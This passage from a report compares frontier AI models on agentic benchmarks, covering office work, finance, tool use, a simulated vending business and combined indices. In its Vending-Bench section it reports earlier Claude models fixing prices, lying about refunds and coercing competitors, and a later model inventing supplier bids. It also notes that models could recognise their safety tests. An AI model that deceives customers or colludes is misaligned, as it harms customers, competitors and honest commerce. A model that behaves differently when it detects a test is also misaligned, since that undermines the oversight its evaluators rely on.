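Artificial Analysis also measured how many turns and output tokens the models used. A turn is one round in which the model acts and gets a result back. Opus 4.8 took 15% fewer turns per task than Opus 4.7 and produced 35% fewer output tokens, but it still took about 30% more turns than GPT-5.5.

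In June, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with GDPval-AA v2, which rotates between several leading models as judges and raises the limit from 100 turns to 250. On this version, Artificial Analysis (2026) rates Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. The 107-point gap implies a 65% win rate for Opus 4.8, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't come from one judge's bias or the old turn limit.

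### OpenAI's GDPval percentage measures something else

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, a figure SuanNi repeats in *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA*. OpenAI has people with experience in the occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* puts this 84.9% in the same row as the 67% for Opus 4.8 and names Opus 4.8 the winner. But the 84.9% is GPT-5.5's result against human professionals, while the 67% is Opus 4.8's result against GPT-5.5. OpenAI's figure also counts ties as full wins, while an Elo win rate counts them as half.

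GDPval-AA v2 sets human performance at 1,000, so GPT-5.5's rating of 1,531 implies that it beats the human work about 95% of the time. That is well above OpenAI's figure of 84.9%, even though OpenAI's figure also includes ties. AI judges may rate AI-written work higher than human experts do. The Elo formula is also less reliable across such large gaps, so the 95% may be inaccurate. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how the models compare with each other than of how they compare with people.

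### Finance, software tools and business workflows

The other three office tests have definite answers or conditions to check.

| Test | Who ran it | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Vals AI | 53.9 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 57.9 |
| MCP Atlas | Scale AI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 83.6 |
| AutomationBench | Zapier | 15.5 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 14.5 |

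Finance Agent v2 tests how well a model can research public companies using their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vals AI released this version in May 2026 and made it much harder than the last one. Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% on the old version and 51.5% on the new one. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 4.0 points, almost twice Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5.

MCP Atlas is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. It uses real tools that return real data. The model has to find the right tools, call them in a sensible order, handle errors and combine the results into an answer.

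Scale AI changed the MCP Atlas set-up in April to use a budget of 100 tool calls and an updated judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 69.2% in Google's February listing to 78.2% in Anthropic's table, which suggests how much the change can affect scores. The nine-point rise is larger than Opus 4.8's lead over either rival, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8's answers covered 86.2% of the required claims on average, and concludes that most of its failing answers were partly right. The average alone doesn't establish that. If every passing answer covered all its claims, the failing answers would have covered only about 22% of theirs on average. Anthropic's conclusion is more plausible if many passing answers missed a claim or two.

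AutomationBench is the hardest of the three. Each task puts the agent in a simulated company that uses some of 47 apps, including customer databases, Slack and Google Workspace. The agent gets a single instruction and must work out which apps and functions to use, often making dozens of calls that depend on one another. It must also follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. A program checks the final state of the apps, for example whether the right customer records changed, and the agent fails the task if any check fails.

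Zapier's leaderboard uses private tasks, which makes contamination much less likely. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only 2.6 points, so the number of tasks matters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a private set of 657 tasks in its own later version of the test. If Zapier used a set of about that size, Opus 4.8 solved roughly 17 more tasks than GPT-5.5, a lead of 1.4 standard errors. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would be more than three standard errors, and its 1.0-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash would mean very little.

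Artificial Analysis scores its version differently. An agent gets zero on a task if it breaks a rule, and otherwise gets the percentage of objectives it completed. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model.

Strict marking also lowers scores sharply on legal work. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives the agent a folder of emails, templates and client files, and a short request like one a partner might send a junior lawyer. The median task has 56 criteria. In Anthropic's run, Opus 4.8 met 89% of the criteria but met all of them on only 9.6% of tasks. If the misses were spread at random, a task with 56 criteria would pass about 0.15% of the time, so they must cluster on certain tasks. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass rate in Harvey's own evaluation on unpublished tasks, but doesn't give any rival's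 score.

When Opus 4.8 came out, Gemini 3.5 Flash also led the public leaderboard for Toolathlon, the 108-task test of tool use, with 56.5%. Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% on Anthropic's own harness, which Anthropic estimates adds about three points. Without those points, it would lead Flash by less than one task. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists 55.6% for GPT-5.5, which is also within a task or two of Flash. Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published, so all three models are closer to the practical maximum than their scores suggest.

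### Vending-Bench 2: a year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, built Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It emails suppliers, negotiates prices, orders stock and decides what to charge. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries arrive late or never, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

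| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, max effort | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.7, high effort | $7,971 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| Opus 4.8, high effort | $5,787 |
| Opus 4.8, max effort | $2,992 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Doroshenko, who listed GPT-5.5 third among 35 models in April. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) agrees on the order and calls Opus 4.8 "much worse" than both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also lost to both in Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete for the same customers.

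Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes basic mistakes by Opus 4.8. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged well above its competitors for a Coke and kept the price up after sales had stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning".

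Andon Labs suspects that memory explains why more effort made things worse. As on BrowseComp, the harness condenses the agent's text when it grows too long, and details can get lost. At max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, and the harness condensed its text more than twice as often. The model also rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

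Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 at max effort earned almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 at high effort while using about as many reasoning tokens. Anthropic offers a change in training as another cause. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after discovering that it had contributed to dishonest behaviour. This explanation fits the scams and the weak bargaining well, but the overpriced Coke less obviously.

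Part of the older models' success came from conduct that few businesses would want. Andon Labs had caught Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview fixing prices, lying about refunds or using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price fixing, and less often. It seemed to hold back more to avoid punishment than for ethical reasons. In one run it declined to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules".

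The same trade-off appears in a later record. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 while inventing supplier bids. Vending-Bench measures only money, so a lower score can partly reflect better behaviour. But Opus 4.8 also paid fraudsters and left the machine empty, which are plain failures in managing a long project.

Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the models' conduct using Petri, an open-source tool in which AI models play out scenarios with the model under test. Three judges, each from a different developer, scored 346 scenarios for problems such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than competing models on nearly all of the six measures. However, the simulated users and tools may make the scenarios easy to recognise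 as tests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could readily distinguish the company's own simulated tests from real use.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into a single score out of 100, called the Intelligence Index. Version 4.0, in use when Opus 4.8 came out, had ten tests in four equally weighted categories. Version 4.1 followed in June with different tests and weights.

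| Category in version 4.0 | Test in version 4.0 | What it tests | Replacement and weight in version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | office work | GDPval-AA v2, 20% |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | customer support | τ³-Bench Banking, 14% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | command-line work | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16% |
| Coding | SciCode | scientific programming | same test, 8% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual recall | same test, 12% |
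| General | AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | same test, 6% |
| General | IFBench | following exact instructions | none |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | same test, 12% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | same test, 6% |
| Science | CritPt | research physics | same test, 6% |

Opus 4.8 ranked first on version 4.0 with 61.4, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 60.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had scored 57.3. Opus 4.8 gained 6.8 points over Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench Hard, 5.9 on τ²-Bench Telecom and 3.6 on IFBench, while its scores on AA-LCR, GPQA Diamond and SciCode barely changed.

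An Elo rating must be converted to a percentage before it can be averaged with other scores. For a newer office test, Artificial Analysis does this by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The same formula converts the GDPval-AA ratings to 69.5% for Opus 4.8 and 63.5% for GPT-5.5. If the two agent tests counted equally, this 6-point lead accounts for about 0.8 points, or roughly two thirds, of Opus 4.8's 1.2-point lead on the overall index.

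First place on the index therefore depends heavily on how much weight it gives office work. Someone who mainly needs help with physics problems, on which GPT-5.5 did better, could reasonably weight the tests differently and get a different winner. Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini is larger, but Gemini matches or beats it on several of the tests in the average.

Opus 4.8 also costs more to run than GPT-5.5. On version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $1.78 for Opus 4.8 and $0.99 for GPT-5.5. At max effort, Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than GPT-5.5 and costs 80% more. Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes per task, GPT-5.5 took 3.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.6, counting only the time spent generating text.

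### Why later index scores are not comparable

Opus 4.8 held first place for thirteen days. Claude Fable 5 replaced it on 10 June, almost five points ahead of the best model from any other company. Six days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, which put Fable 5 at 60, Opus 4.8 at 56, GPT-5.5 at 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, so Opus 4.8 was again the highest-scoring model that customers could use.

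The scores of all three older models fell, although the models themselves had not changed. Harder versions replaced three of the tests, and the index dropped IFBench because leading models' scores on it had become too similar. Half the index's weight now goes to GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking, which all require the model to act as an agent. Gemini lost about 11 points and Opus 4.8 about 5, so Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini grew from 4 points to 10. Its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed at about one point.

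Comparing scores from different versions can badly understate progress. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1, which used newer grading models and gave slightly higher scores. That is less than two points above Opus 4.8's original 61.4, but about seven points above the 56 that Opus 4.8 scored on version 4.1, before subtracting whatever the new graders added.

GDPval-AA ratings also can't be compared directly across versions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with a rating of 1,866, while Opus 4.8 scored 1,890 on the first version. Artificial Analysis now sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600, so the two ratings have no common reference point.

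By late 2026, the index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests. Only AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench remain from version 4.0, all revised. GDPval-AA no longer counts towards the total. Its main replacement, AA-Briefcase, gives models office projects that run over several simulated weeks and draw on thousands of files. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now help to mark newer models' work on that test, with Artificial Analysis picking one of the three to decide whether the work passes each item on a checklist.

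### Other combined rankings

Doroshenko lists Opus 4.8 first among 20 models on the Vals Index, Vals AI's combined score, with 70.17. Vals AI, which also ran Finance Agent v2, is a second outside evaluator to rank Opus 4.8 first, though the index score alone doesn't show which skills account for the ranking.

Doroshenko's digest also merges results from many leaderboards into one large Elo list. Opus 4.8 entered it in 52nd place out of 869, just below DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though it was first on the Vals Index, FrontierSWE and several other tests in the same edition. The list has separate entries for different labels of the same model. In April, "GPT-5.5 (xHigh)" was sixth with 2,054 points, while plain "GPT-5.5" was 64th with 1,861. Each entry has scores from different tests, so its rank depends on which leaderboards used which label. This makes the rankings weak evidence about any of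 the three models.
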